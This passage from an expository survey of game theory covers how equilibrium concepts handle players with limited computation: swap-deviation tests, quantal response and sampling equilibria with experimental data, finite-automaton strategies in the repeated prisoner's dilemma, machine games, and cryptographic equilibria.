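Farina and Pipis (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games*, proposed a stricter test, in which the player hears the whole plan but may change it only by a linear rule. In the two-room game, Row's probability of pressing 1 in room 1 must have the form $c+a_1x_1+a_2x_2$. This stays between 0 and 1 only if the rule is a mixture of rules that ignore both recommendations, copy one, or reverse one. Copying $x_2$ is such a rule, so the distribution above fails the linear test.

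Now suppose the mediator tells Column to press 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and 0 if they are the same. Row learns nothing about Column's button from either recommendation alone, so no linear rule beats a coin toss. But Row could match every time by comparing $x_1$ and $x_2$. This distribution therefore passes the linear test but is not a correlated equilibrium.

A quadratic rule can detect whether the two recommendations differ, because $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ is 1 exactly when they do. With thirty rooms instead of two, a linear rule has 31 coefficients per room and a quadratic rule has 466, while an arbitrary rule needs about a billion. In 2025, Brian Hu Zhang and six co-authors studied deviations given by low-degree polynomials. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) relates such deviations to a player who can question several mediators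 at once.

However, a deviation of high degree can still be easy to think of. Suppose only room 1 pays, and Column presses 1 when an odd number of Row's thirty recommendations are 1. No polynomial rule of degree below 30 does better than chance, so the distribution passes all those tests. Yet Row could match Column every time by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd. These sets of deviations suit the algorithms that look for equilibria, but a player with very little computing power may still spot a deviation outside them.

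### Why linear deviations are easier

Farina and Pipis (2024), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, showed that three conditions are enough for computing an exact equilibrium in polynomial time:

- Someone can efficiently compute how a player's expected payoff depends on its own strategy when the others randomise independently.
- Every deviation in Φ is linear and always produces a strategy that the player is allowed to use.
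- Φ is a region with flat faces, and a fast test can either confirm that a deviation belongs to Φ or give an inequality that it violates.

Their algorithm generalises the ellipsoid method for games with few actions. It has to find a strategy $x$ with $\varphi(x)=x$, whereas the earlier method had to find proportions in which switching between actions balanced out. For a linear $\varphi$, finding $x$ means solving linear equations. Linearity also means that deviating from each recommendation has the same average effect as deviating from the average recommendation, so a player whose recommendations average to $x$ gains nothing from $\varphi$.

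In a game with a payoff table, the linear deviations include every way of replacing one action with another, so this result covers the older one. In game trees, the linear deviations leave out some possible deviations, as the two-room game shows, but the 2023 paper had already described the set of linear deviations with polynomially many inequalities. In 2025, Daskalakis, Farina and three co-authors extended the linear case to general convex strategy sets, according to *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026).

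Nonlinear deviations again make fixed points hard to find, perhaps PPAD-hard even for a single deviation $\varphi$. Zhang and colleagues instead use an *expected* fixed point, a distribution over strategies whose average stays the same when $\varphi$ is applied to each strategy. As with fixed sets, applying $\varphi$ a hundred times from any starting strategy gives an approximate one. If the player chooses uniformly among the first hundred strategies, $\varphi$ changes the average by only a hundredth of the distance between the start and the end. Preserving the average is enough if payoffs are linear in the player's own strategy.

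For polynomials of a fixed low degree, the running time of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm grows with the number of digits of accuracy. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for concave payoffs, such as the squared distances in the imitation game.

### Deviations that a player's own search can find

The deviations a player tests could depend on its computing power rather than on a mathematician's choice. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) takes this approach to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates fake data and another is trained to tell it from real data. The networks play a zero-sum game. It has finitely many strategies because a computer stores each network's settings with limited precision, but far too many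 for either player to find a best response.

Let $f_i(\mu_j)$ be the strategy that player $i$'s search procedure returns when the opponent uses the mixed strategy $\mu_j$. A pair of mixed strategies is a *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium* if

$$u_i(\mu_i,\mu_j)\ \ge\ u_i(f_i(\mu_j),\mu_j)$$

for both players. In other words, each player runs its search once and finds nothing better than what it is already doing.

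Oliehoek and his co-authors find such an equilibrium by building up a small payoff table. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. Each player's search returns paper, so they add paper to the table, and in the new table's equilibrium both play paper. The searches then return scissors, which the players also add. With all three actions in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no search can improve on that.

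In a finite zero-sum game with deterministic searches, this procedure always stops, because each round adds at least one new strategy and there are only finitely many. A resource-bounded equilibrium therefore exists. Nash's theorem gives the same conclusion for other finite games. If a smaller game contains only the strategies that the players' searches can return, any Nash equilibrium of it is a resource-bounded equilibrium of the original. But finding one may be hard, because linear programming solves the smaller game only in the zero-sum case.

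A poor search makes the definition easier to satisfy, which is its weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, if neither player's search can return scissors, the procedure stops when both play paper, and an outsider who thinks of scissors beats them every time. In Chicken, if both searches return only Swerve, both drivers swerving is a resource-bounded equilibrium, although either could gain 1 by daring. Reducing the set of strategies the searches can return never removes an equilibrium and may add many.

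Oliehoek and colleagues prove that their equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium if both players' searches always come within ε of a best response. Where checking a best response is hard, a fast search probably cannot guarantee that. Their definition also gives each player only one search, while the training procedure repeats the searches in every round. The definition describes where training stops, but it doesn't explain how players limited to one search each would get there.

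In their experiments, the real data came from 9 or 16 clusters of points. Ordinary adversarial networks missed whole clusters, while the mixtures of networks covered every cluster. In one case the mixture had 1,463 parameters and the ordinary network had 7,653. New networks trained to attack the solutions found almost no way to exploit the mixtures, but even small ones could exploit the ordinary networks. This is good evidence that the mixtures were closer to equilibrium, but the attackers' search was also limited, so a stronger attacker might still find an improvement.

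### Quantal response equilibrium

Other proposals let players consider every action but sometimes pick the wrong one. In the *quantal response equilibrium* of McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, players choose better actions more often, without always choosing the best. In the most common version, called logit, a player chooses action $a$ with probability

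$$\frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}},$$

where $u(a)$ is the action's expected payoff against the others' strategies. At $\lambda=0$ every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. The strategies form an equilibrium if each is a noisy response of this kind to the others. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that one always exists, and that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors vanish.

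Goeree and Holt's matching-pennies games show how different the predictions can be. The payoffs are in cents, with Row's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | X, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

X is 80 in the symmetric game and 320 or 44 in the other two. Row's Nash equilibrium probabilities depend only on Column's payoffs, which are the same in all three games, so Row should choose Top half the time in each.

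To solve the game with X = 320, measure payoffs in units of 40 cents. Let $p$ be the probability of Top and $q$ the probability of Left. Top's expected payoff exceeds Bottom's by $8q-1$, and Left's exceeds Right's by $1-2p$. The logit conditions are then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\lambda(8q-1),\qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\lambda(1-2p).$$

With $\lambda=3$, the solution is $p\approx0.76$ and $q\approx0.17$. We can check this by computing each player's odds. If Column goes Left 17.3% of the time, Top is better for Row by 0.385, so the odds of Top are $e^{1.16}$, or about 3.2 to 1. If Row chooses Top 76% of the time, Right is better for Column by 0.52, so the odds of Right are about 4.8 to 1. Unlike in Nash equilibrium, a higher payoff for Top makes Row choose it more often.

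### The matching-pennies experiments

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had fifty economics students at the University of Virginia, in five groups of ten, play each game once, for money, with a randomly chosen partner. The table compares the percentages choosing Top and Left with the two predictions.

| X | Nash equilibrium | Logit equilibrium, λ = 3 | Observed |
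|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 48, 48 |
| 320 | 50, 12.5 | 76, 17 | 96, 16 |
| 44 | 50, 91 | 35, 72 | 8, 80 |

The Nash prediction fits the symmetric game well but fails badly for Row in the other two. Row players followed their own payoffs, and most Column players seem to have anticipated this. Confusion from playing the game only once does not fully explain these results, because Jack Ochs found that Row players in a similar game still chose Top well over half the time after as many as fifty rounds.

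Logit equilibrium correctly predicts the direction of the shift in the Row players' choices, but not its size. If both players have the same λ, no value of λ puts the probability of Top above 85% in the 320 game or below 34% in the 44 game. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) also finds that a common λ fits the Column players fairly well but misses the large shift by the Row players.

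Other kinds of error can fit the data better, but Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response can explain any behaviour in any game unless the analyst restricts the errors further. A common restriction is that players must choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* uses an asymmetric matching-pennies game to show how much this restriction rules out.

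In the 320 game, Top is better when $q$ is above 1/8, and Left is better when $p$ is below 1/2. If players choose the better action more often, then $p$ must be above 1/2, because a lower $p$ or one equal to 1/2 would make $q$ at least 1/2, which would make Top better and require $p$ to be above 1/2. It also follows that $q$ must be between 1/8 and 1/2. These limits exclude about 81% of the possible pairs but allow the observed $p$ of 96% and $q$ of 16%. The same reasoning allows the observed choices in the 44 game, so the data contradict the logit formula but not this broader assumption.

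### What quantal response leaves to compute

Quantal response players make mistakes only when they choose an action. They already know the exact expected payoff of every action against the others' true strategies, which can be very hard to compute in a succinct game. Those strategies are also noisy responses to everyone else's, so the players' beliefs are correct only at a fixed point, which must also be found.

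There is also evidence against the assumption that players' beliefs are correct. *M Equilibrium* (2018) measured both beliefs and choices in five asymmetric matching-pennies games and found that beliefs were varied and incorrect. *S Equilibrium* (2023) describes quantal response equilibrium, like Nash equilibrium, as "a model of choices not beliefs".

Adding noise does not make the fixed point easy to find either. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and a player has $N$ actions, the player's logit response earns at most $(\ln N)/\lambda$ less than a best response. With 1,000 actions and $\lambda=691$, this bound is about 0.01, so a logit equilibrium is also a 0.01-equilibrium. A method that found logit equilibria in time polynomial in $N$ and $\lambda$ would therefore find, in polynomial time, the approximate Nash equilibria that Chen, Deng and Teng proved PPAD-hard to find.

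The calculation is easy when the players are noisy enough. In a two-player game with λ below 2, if each player repeatedly responds to the other, their strategies converge quickly to the logit equilibrium from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most $\lambda/2$. But these players choose an action worth 1 at most 7.4 times as often as an action worth 0. In the 320 game with the table's λ of 3, which is 21 on this scale, the strategies don't converge under this procedure. If both players start by choosing each action with probability one half, Row's probability of Top jumps above 99% and two rounds later falls to about 13%.

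McKelvey and Palfrey offered quantal response equilibrium as a statistical model for experimental data, which need not explain how people reach equilibrium. But how to reach equilibrium is the main difficulty for players who cannot compute their equilibrium strategies, and the concept does not address it.

### Sampling equilibrium

Players could avoid much of this reasoning by trying things out. Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, imagine a newcomer to a town who drives each route to work once and then keeps to the best one. The newcomer doesn't need to know what the other drivers want, or even that they affect the traffic. But the newcomer may choose the wrong route through bad luck, for example by trying the road that is usually fastest on the day of a baseball game.

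In their *S(1)-equilibrium*, a new player tries each action once, against separately drawn opponents, and adopts the one with the highest payoff. Play is in equilibrium if the probability that a new player adopts each action equals the share of the population already using it. Brouwer's theorem again guarantees that such an equilibrium exists.

Suppose that a share $s$ of the drivers in Chicken swerve. A newcomer who tries each action once gets 6 or 2 from Swerve and 7 or 0 from Dare. Swerve does better exactly when the newcomer tried Dare against a driver who also dared, which happens with probability $1-s$. In equilibrium $s=1-s$, so half the drivers swerve, compared with two thirds in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

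Sampling can make people choose actions that are never best. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people each own two books. Each person values their own books at 1 apiece and the other's at 3. They decide separately how many to give away. Keeping both is best whatever the other person does. But someone who gave away both books and received two, for a payoff of 6, then kept both and received none, for a payoff of 2, will conclude that giving is better. In one S(1)-equilibrium, people give away one book 28% of the time and both books 20% of the time.

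If players try each action $K$ times and compare averages, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria as $K$ grows. But more testing can make the players worse off. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's games, both actions yield 0 against an opponent who uses the first action. Against an opponent who uses the second, the first action yields 2 and the second yields 1. Players who try each action once get about 0.66 on average. As $K$ grows, the share of players using the first action approaches 1 and the average payoff falls towards 0.

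In the matching-pennies experiments, trying each action once would lead 56% of Row players to choose Top when X is 320 and 44% when X is 44. Both shifts from 50% are much smaller than the observed ones. With single trials only the order of the payoffs matters, so raising X to 320 has no more effect than raising it to 81. With larger samples, the size of the payoffs also matters.

Sampling models have done better in comparisons using repeated games. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) cites Selten and Thorsten Chmura's 2008 finding that sampling models often fit observed play better than quantal response. Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Goeree later corrected some errors in the 2008 analysis and found that the models fit about equally well, and all better than Nash equilibrium.

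Like quantal response equilibrium, sampling equilibrium is a fixed point, so the outcomes a player samples must come from the others' equilibrium play. Osborne and Rubinstein compare this to Nash's requirement of correct beliefs. But a player who samples doesn't have to compute those beliefs, because trying an action against a real opponent gives a sample of how opponents actually play. The population still has to reach the equilibrium, and Osborne and Rubinstein's static model doesn't show that it will.

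In Osawa's model, which combines sampling with noise, each player observes the actions of $k$ others, works out what its own actions would earn against that sample, and responds by the logit rule. Osawa proves that when $k=1$, any game played within a single large population has exactly one equilibrium, and that play converges to it from any starting point.

A player who sees only one opponent has a fixed response to each action it might see, so the shares in the next round depend linearly on the current ones. In Chicken with $\lambda=1$, a driver who has just seen someone swerve swerves with probability 0.27, and one who has just seen someone dare swerves with probability 0.88. The equilibrium share $s$ of drivers who swerve solves $s=0.27s+0.88(1-s)$, which gives about 55%. With a payoff table, computing the equilibrium requires solving only linear equations, for any number of actions.

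These equilibria are easy to find only when the players take very small samples. With larger samples the equations are no longer linear, and as the sample grows and the noise shrinks, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria, which are hard to find in general. Sampling also helps little when a player has an enormous number of actions. The driver crossing the street grid could observe a few other drivers and compute a good route, but could not try all 138 billion routes even once.

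## What changes when thinking costs something?

A driver who compares three routes and takes the best may be behaving sensibly, since comparing thousands more could take more time than it saves. None of the equilibria discussed so far account for this, because a player's payoff never depends on how much computing it does. Another family of models keeps the exact best-response test but changes the game. Players choose programs, and either the programs have a size limit or a player's payoff falls as its program uses more resources.

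### Too little memory to count the rounds

The simplest programs in these models are finite automata. An automaton has a fixed list of states and starts in one of them. Each state specifies an action and the next state for each action the opponent might take. Grim trigger needs two states, one that cooperates until the opponent defects and one that defects forever.

Suppose Row and Column play the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player) for a known number of rounds, $T$, and add up their payoffs. With no limit on their programs, both defect in every round in any equilibrium. Cooperating in the last round can't earn a future reward, so both defect there. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

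Now suppose that every automaton must have fewer than $T$ states, and that both players use grim trigger. The only profitable deviation is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 1. But an automaton with fewer than $T$ states must repeat a state within $T$ rounds, and it then cycles for as long as its opponent cooperates. If it defects in the last round, it must also have defected in an earlier one, and it loses more from the punishment than it gains from defecting. For example, defecting in the last two rounds earns 4 + 1 instead of 3 + 3. So mutual grim trigger is an equilibrium.

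Neyman (1985) showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* that cooperation is possible even when the automata have many more states than they need to count the rounds. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, also by Neyman, states the theorem as follows. For any positive whole number $k$, if the number of rounds $T$ is large enough and both automata may have between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$ states, then some mixed-strategy equilibrium gives each player a payoff within $1/k$ of 3 per round.

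The proof relies on filling up the opponent's memory. *Rationality and Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture, outlines a later version by Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis. Each player opens with a random string of cooperations and defections, called its "business card". After some rounds that even out the scores, the players cooperate, but at intervals each must play back a string that combines the two cards. Any mistake leads to permanent defection.

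With ten-round cards, Row needs states for each of the 1,024 cards that Column might play. To defect in the last round against one card, Row also needs about $T$ states for counting, and it can get them only by giving up its ability to answer other cards. Row would gain 1 if Column played that card, but would lose most of the benefit of cooperation if Column played one that Row could no longer answer.

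The limit on the number of states stops mattering only when it is exponential in the number of rounds, $T$. An automaton with $2^T-1$ states, about $10^{30}$ for 100 rounds, can have a separate state for everything the opponent might have done so far. It can then carry out any strategy, and both players defect throughout.

This is an unconvincing account of why people cooperate, because people don't exchange business cards in code. Limited memory also allows many outcomes besides cooperation, so the theorem doesn't show that cooperation is likely. Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that, as the game gets longer, automata of moderate size can support essentially every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least its minmax payoff.

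### Paying for each state

In Rubinstein (1986), *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game goes on forever and players can use finite automata of any size. Players care first about their average payoff, and among automata that earn the same, they prefer the one with the fewest states. This is like subtracting a tiny amount from the payoff for each state. (This is Ariel Rubinstein, who later proposed sampling equilibrium with Osborne, not Aviad Rubinstein, who proved the hardness theorem that assumes PPAD-ETH.)

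The fee rules out mutual grim trigger. Under it, both players always cooperate, so neither uses its punishment state. Row can drop that state, keep its payoff and save the fee.

Rubinstein's later chapter *Complexity Considerations* describes a two-state automaton that avoids this problem by using its punishment state at the start:

- In the punishing state, where it starts, it defects. It moves to the friendly state once the opponent also defects.
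- In the friendly state it cooperates. It returns to the punishing state if the opponent defects.

If both players use this automaton, they defect once and then cooperate forever. Suppose that they discount future payoffs with $\delta=0.9$. Row's options against it include the following:

| Row's automaton | States | Row's payoffs | Discounted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one | 2 | 1, 3, 3, 3, … | 2.80 |
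| Always defect | 1 | 1, 4, 1, 4, … | 2.42 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |

No automaton of any size earns more than 2.80. Defecting in the friendly phase gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in the next round, or 1.8 after discounting. Row could save one state by always defecting, but this would lower its payoff by about 0.38. The pair is therefore an equilibrium if each state reduces a player's payoff by less than that.

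This equilibrium holds only if the players cannot change automata during the game. After the first round the punishing state is no longer needed, and either player would like to drop it. Rubinstein's 1986 definition requires each automaton to stay optimal at every stage of play, and he proved that permanent cooperation is impossible under this requirement.

The players can still take turns cooperating. In one solution, each player has a generous state, in which it cooperates, and a receiving state, in which it defects. It returns to the generous state only after the other player has cooperated. Row gets 4 and 0 alternately, an average of 2. Row needs both states because always defecting would earn an average of 1 and always cooperating 1.5. The threat of punishment requires no extra state, because Row would punish by staying in the receiving state.

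Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, found that such fees greatly reduce the set of equilibria, even without the requirement at every stage. In equilibrium both automata have the same number of states, and whenever one player changes its action, so does the other. Suppose instead that Row repeatedly cooperates three times and then defects, while Column repeatedly cooperates twice, defects once and cooperates once. Row could use three cooperating states to count to three. But Column defects just before Row does, so Row could save two states by using a single cooperating state and leaving it when Column defects. The original pair of automata is therefore not an equilibrium.

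In the prisoner's dilemma, the players must therefore either always choose the same action as each other or always choose opposite ones. If using more states doesn't lower a player's payoff and the players are patient, Row could alternate between cooperating and defecting while Column always cooperates, giving Row an average payoff of 3.5 and Column 1.5. They can't sustain this pattern if each state lowers its user's payoff even slightly.

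Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, argues that Rubinstein's players are too quick to simplify their strategies. If Row drops its punishment state, Column can profit by always defecting. In Chen's *lean equilibrium*, a player drops a state only if the resulting pair of automata is still a Nash equilibrium in payoffs, so mutual grim trigger survives. But Column can't see that Row has dropped the state, because Row keeps cooperating. Row has reason to keep the state only if Column can inspect Row's automaton or occasionally defects to test it.

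The results also depend on what players are charged for. Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram charged for the arrows between states as well as for the states, so watching the opponent reduced a player's payoff, and only permanent defection remained an equilibrium. A different charge can support cooperation in a game with a known end. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), players automatically see the opponent's last move and are charged only for remembering more than that. *Tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is therefore free, but counting the rounds is not. With the paper's payoffs, defecting in the last round gains 2. If the game has 100 rounds and $\delta=0.95$, that gain is worth only 0.012 at the start, so any larger charge for memory makes mutual tit for tat an equilibrium.

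Halpern and Pass suggest showing players a counter of the rounds left to test whether the cost of counting explains why people cooperate. If it does, the counter should change their behaviour. Such evidence is needed because, as Halpern and Pass admit, an analyst can turn any computable strategies into an equilibrium by making every other strategy costly enough.

### Machine games

Halpern and Pass's general model replaces automata with Turing machines. In a *Bayesian machine game*, chance first gives each player some private information, called its type, according to a known distribution. Each player $i$ has chosen a machine $M_i$ from a set $\mathcal M$. The machine reads the type, and perhaps some random bits, and outputs an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each run of the machine, such as the number of steps or the amount of memory used. The player's payoff is

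$$u_i(t,a,c),$$

where $t$, $a$ and $c$ list everyone's types, actions and complexities. The payoff can depend on the other players' complexities, as in a quiz where a contestant only has to be faster than its rivals.

Let $U_i$ be the expected payoff. The machines form a Nash equilibrium if

$$U_i(M_i,M_{-i})\ \ge\ U_i(M_i',M_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every machine $M_i'$ in $\mathcal M$, where $M_{-i}$ stands for the other players' machines. This is the usual definition, with machines as the strategies.

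The cost of computation can change a player's best choice even in a one-player game. A player receives a random odd number with $n$ binary digits and can say "prime", say "composite" or play safe. A right answer pays \$2, a wrong one loses \$1,000, and playing safe pays \$1. The player should always test whether the number is prime if computation is free, but otherwise only when the test costs less than the extra \$1 that a right answer pays over playing safe.

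Guessing without any test is a bad idea when $n=100$. About 2.9% of such numbers are prime, so always saying "composite" loses \$27 on average. But primes become rarer as numbers get longer. Beyond about 2,900 digits, fewer than one odd number in 1,002 is prime, and always saying "composite" averages more than the \$1 from playing safe. With 10,000 digits it averages \$1.71. So as $n$ grows, the best program may change from testing to playing safe, and then to guessing. (A modern computer can test a 2,900-digit binary number for far less than a dollar, so playing safe makes most sense for someone working by hand.)

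An intermediate program could, for example, divide the number by 3, say "composite" if there is no remainder and play safe otherwise. It earns \$1.33 on average, so it beats always playing safe if the division costs less than 33 cents.

The player must choose the program before seeing the number, because for any particular number the best program prints the right answer without computing anything. In ordinary Bayesian games, by contrast, a strategy that is optimal in advance is also optimal for each type that can occur.

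### When randomising has a price

Nash's theorem does not extend to machine games. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, show this with rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and a player whose program randomises has a small amount subtracted from their payoff. Against any opposing strategy, some fixed action does at least as well as any mixture and avoids the deduction, so neither player randomises in an equilibrium. But if both players use fixed actions, at least one is not winning and could win by switching, so the game has no equilibrium.

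A game may have no equilibrium if long computations lower a player's payoff, even if randomizing does not. Suppose a program is penalized only for running longer than 10,000 steps, and its only source of randomness is a fair coin. After $m$ tosses every probability is a multiple of $1/2^m$, so no program can play rock, paper and scissors with probability exactly 1/3 each within a fixed number of steps. A program could toss the coin twice, assign the three actions to three of the four results, and start again after two tails, but this would sometimes take more than 10,000 steps.

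In an equilibrium neither player would exceed the free steps, because printing some fixed action does at least as well and uses only free steps. Both players' probabilities would therefore be slightly uneven, and each could find a fixed action that wins more often than it loses. But the players can't both win on average, so at least one is not playing a best response.

Both games do have approximate equilibria. In the game with the fee, both players can randomise evenly, and neither can gain more than the fee by choosing a move without randomising. In the game with free steps, a player can toss a coin to choose a move and play rock if the budget runs out first. If the budget runs out only after 10,000 tails in a row, this happens with probability about $10^{-3010}$, and an opponent can gain at most a small multiple of that.

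The exact version of Nash's theorem holds again if randomising carries no penalty. Suppose that there are finitely many deterministic machines and types, the probabilities and payoffs are computable, and a player can choose among the machines at random and be penalised only for the one it runs. Halpern and Pass proved that the game then has a Nash equilibrium.

The proof makes a payoff table with one row or column for each machine, and the payoffs include the machines' expected costs. Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium of this table. A result in algebra shows that at least one equilibrium has probabilities that a program can compute to any accuracy. The player then tosses a coin to produce the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, stopping as soon as the digits determine which machine to run. For three equally likely actions, the two-toss method above needs 8/3 tosses on average,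 but the number of tosses has no upper limit. The theorem assumes that these tosses cost nothing.

This is easier to accept on Aumann's reading of mixed strategies as beliefs, under which nobody has to toss a coin.

### Costs that leave a game easy to solve

Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai (2006), in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, study a simpler kind of cost. Each strategy has a fixed price, which depends only on that strategy and not on what the opponent does. In their example, two players enter a computer chess match for a \$100,000 prize. Each can buy program A for \$10,000 or program B for \$50,000. Their expected earnings after costs, in thousands of dollars, are as follows, with White's first:

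| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| **White buys A** | 45, 35 | 3, 37 |
| **White buys B** | 43, −3 | 1, −1 |

Program B costs \$40,000 more than A. It adds 38 percentage points to White's chance of winning, worth \$38,000, and 42 points to Black's, worth \$42,000. So White buys A, Black buys B, and Black wins 87% of the time. White would have had the better chance if both had bought the same program.

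Before costs, the players' winnings always add up to \$100,000. After costs, the total varies from 0 to 80 (in thousands of dollars), so the usual results about zero-sum games no longer seem to apply. Ben-Sasson and colleagues show that they still do by imagining that each player pays its cost to the opponent. For example, when both buy A, White's payoff becomes 45 + 10 = 55 and Black's becomes 35 + 10 = 45. The total is now 100 in every cell. The payment each player receives depends only on the opponent's choice, so it doesn't change which program is best for that player. The two games therefore have the same best responses and the same equilibria.

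Linear programming can then find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the table. A simple learning rule also works. If each player keeps choosing a best response to the mixture of actions the other has used so far, those mixtures approach equilibrium in a zero-sum game. They also do so here, because the rule depends only on best responses.

The same paper shows that a *potential game* remains one when strategies have costs. In such a game, a single number, the potential, changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who switches strategy. Suppose two drivers choose between a highway, which takes 10 minutes for one car and 20 for two, and a back road, which takes 12 and 24. The back road has many turns, which each driver dislikes as much as 5 extra minutes, and a driver's payoff is minus the total minutes, including these 5. If both take the highway, a driver who switches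 raises their payoff from −20 to −17. If both take the back road, a driver who switches raises their payoff from −29 to −10. The potential is −30 when both take the highway, −27 when they take different roads and −46 when both take the back road, so it rises by the same 3 or 19 as the payoff of the driver who switches.

The penalties for thinking change the potential by their sum, and each driver controls only its own penalty. Every improvement therefore raises the potential, so if the drivers keep making improvements one at a time, they must eventually reach an equilibrium.

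These results require that the charge for running a program not depend on the opponent. This condition could fail if the chess players rented computers by the hour, because White's bill could depend on how long Black's program made the game last. The results also require a table of strategies small enough to solve easily, such as one with two programs per player rather than one listing every possible chess program.

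### Who chooses the program?

All these models deduct from a player's payoff for running its program but not for choosing it. To choose between three simple programs in the primality game, the player had to know how common primes are among long numbers, and the model assumed it already did. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, there are about $10^{23}$ ways to write down an automaton with ten states. A player who can find the best of them with no deduction is still an unbounded reasoner when choosing its program.

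Rubinstein wrote at the outset, "I do not deal with the costs of computing optimal behavioral rules." In *Complexity Considerations* he adds that the choice is in some sense harder than in the ordinary repeated game, since the player must weigh complexity as well as payoff. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis studied how hard such choices can be in games where short strings represent strategies and a fast program computes the payoffs. They showed that deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium that gives both players at least some stated payoff is complete for NEXP, a class that includes problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

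We could also reduce a player's utility for the computation it uses to choose a program. The player would then use a program to make that choice, but something would still have to choose the first program. Halpern and Pass suggest starting each player with a few programs that it understands, one of which lets it think and perhaps discover more. The player acts when it believes that it has enough good alternatives. But whether more thinking would be worthwhile depends on programs the player hasn't discovered yet, so the definition still needs an account of how the player forms that belief.

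One way to avoid the regress is to assume that evolution, rather than the players, selects the programs that do well. Ho, in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, simulated this with a genetic algorithm, which copies successful automata and varies them at random. The population mostly defected at first but came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when Ho penalised large automata.

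So selection can produce cooperative programs without anyone designing them, at least in one game. But selection needs time, so Jain's argument about the laptop and the market applies to it too. Selection may also undermine a cooperative population it has produced. Among players who all use grim trigger, a variant without the punishment state does equally well, or better if each state lowers a player's payoff. Once such variants are common, defectors can exploit them.

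Rubinstein replies that a capable decision maker may design rules for less capable agents. A company's head office might spend months writing a procedure that a clerk can follow in a minute. This makes sense when many people use the same procedure, because one that costs a million dollars to write and runs a billion times costs a tenth of a cent per use. But this explanation of bounded clerks assumes a much less bounded head office. If a rival company is also writing a procedure, the two head offices are playing the machine game and have to find its equilibrium themselves.

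Halpern and Pass offer a different reply for published strategies, such as programs on a web page. A player can use the published program without effort but must work to write any other. This can turn an ε-equilibrium into an exact one. When both drivers in Chicken swerve with probability 0.7, neither can gain more than 0.07 by changing. If they downloaded programs that swerve with this probability, and writing another would lower a driver's payoff by 0.08, both would keep the programs they have.

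Somebody still has to find the published strategies, and writing a replacement has to take more effort than the player would gain from it. In Chicken the best replacement is "always dare", which takes no effort to write. Even a complicated replacement has to be written only once, since its author could publish it for everyone else. The reply is more convincing for cryptographic protocols, the example that Halpern and Pass give, because a program that profitably breaks a good protocol may need more computing power than anyone has.

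## What changes when every strategy must be an efficient program?

Breaking a good code takes more computation than anyone has. Cryptographers model this limit by allowing every program that runs in polynomial time and ignoring all others, with no penalty for the computation an allowed program uses. If game theorists restrict strategies in the same way, players can keep secrets from each other even when every message is public. They can then reach equilibria that players with unlimited computation could not, but the restriction also leaves some games with no equilibrium.

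### Computational Nash equilibrium

*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) gives a short example using a one-way permutation $f$, which rearranges the strings of $n$ bits and is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

1. Row picks a string $x$ and sends $f(x)$.
2. Column sends back a string $z$. Column wins 1 from Row if $z=x$ and otherwise loses 1.

With unlimited computation, Column always wins because it can try every string until it finds $x$. If both players must use efficient programs, Column can't recover $x$ from Row's message in time, even though the message determines $x$. It is then an equilibrium for Row to pick $x$ at random and for Column to guess at random.

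Column's guess is not quite a best response, because Column could first apply $f$ to some candidates and compare the results with Row's message. With $n=100$, testing a million candidates raises its chance of winning by less than $10^{-24}$. Testing two million helps twice as much, so there is always a slightly better program. Under the usual definition, this game would therefore have no equilibrium.

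The remedy is to ignore negligible gains. A function of $n$ is negligible if, for every power $c$, it is eventually smaller than $1/n^c$. For example, the chance of finding $x$ with $n^{5}$ guesses is negligible, but $1/n^{5}$ is not.

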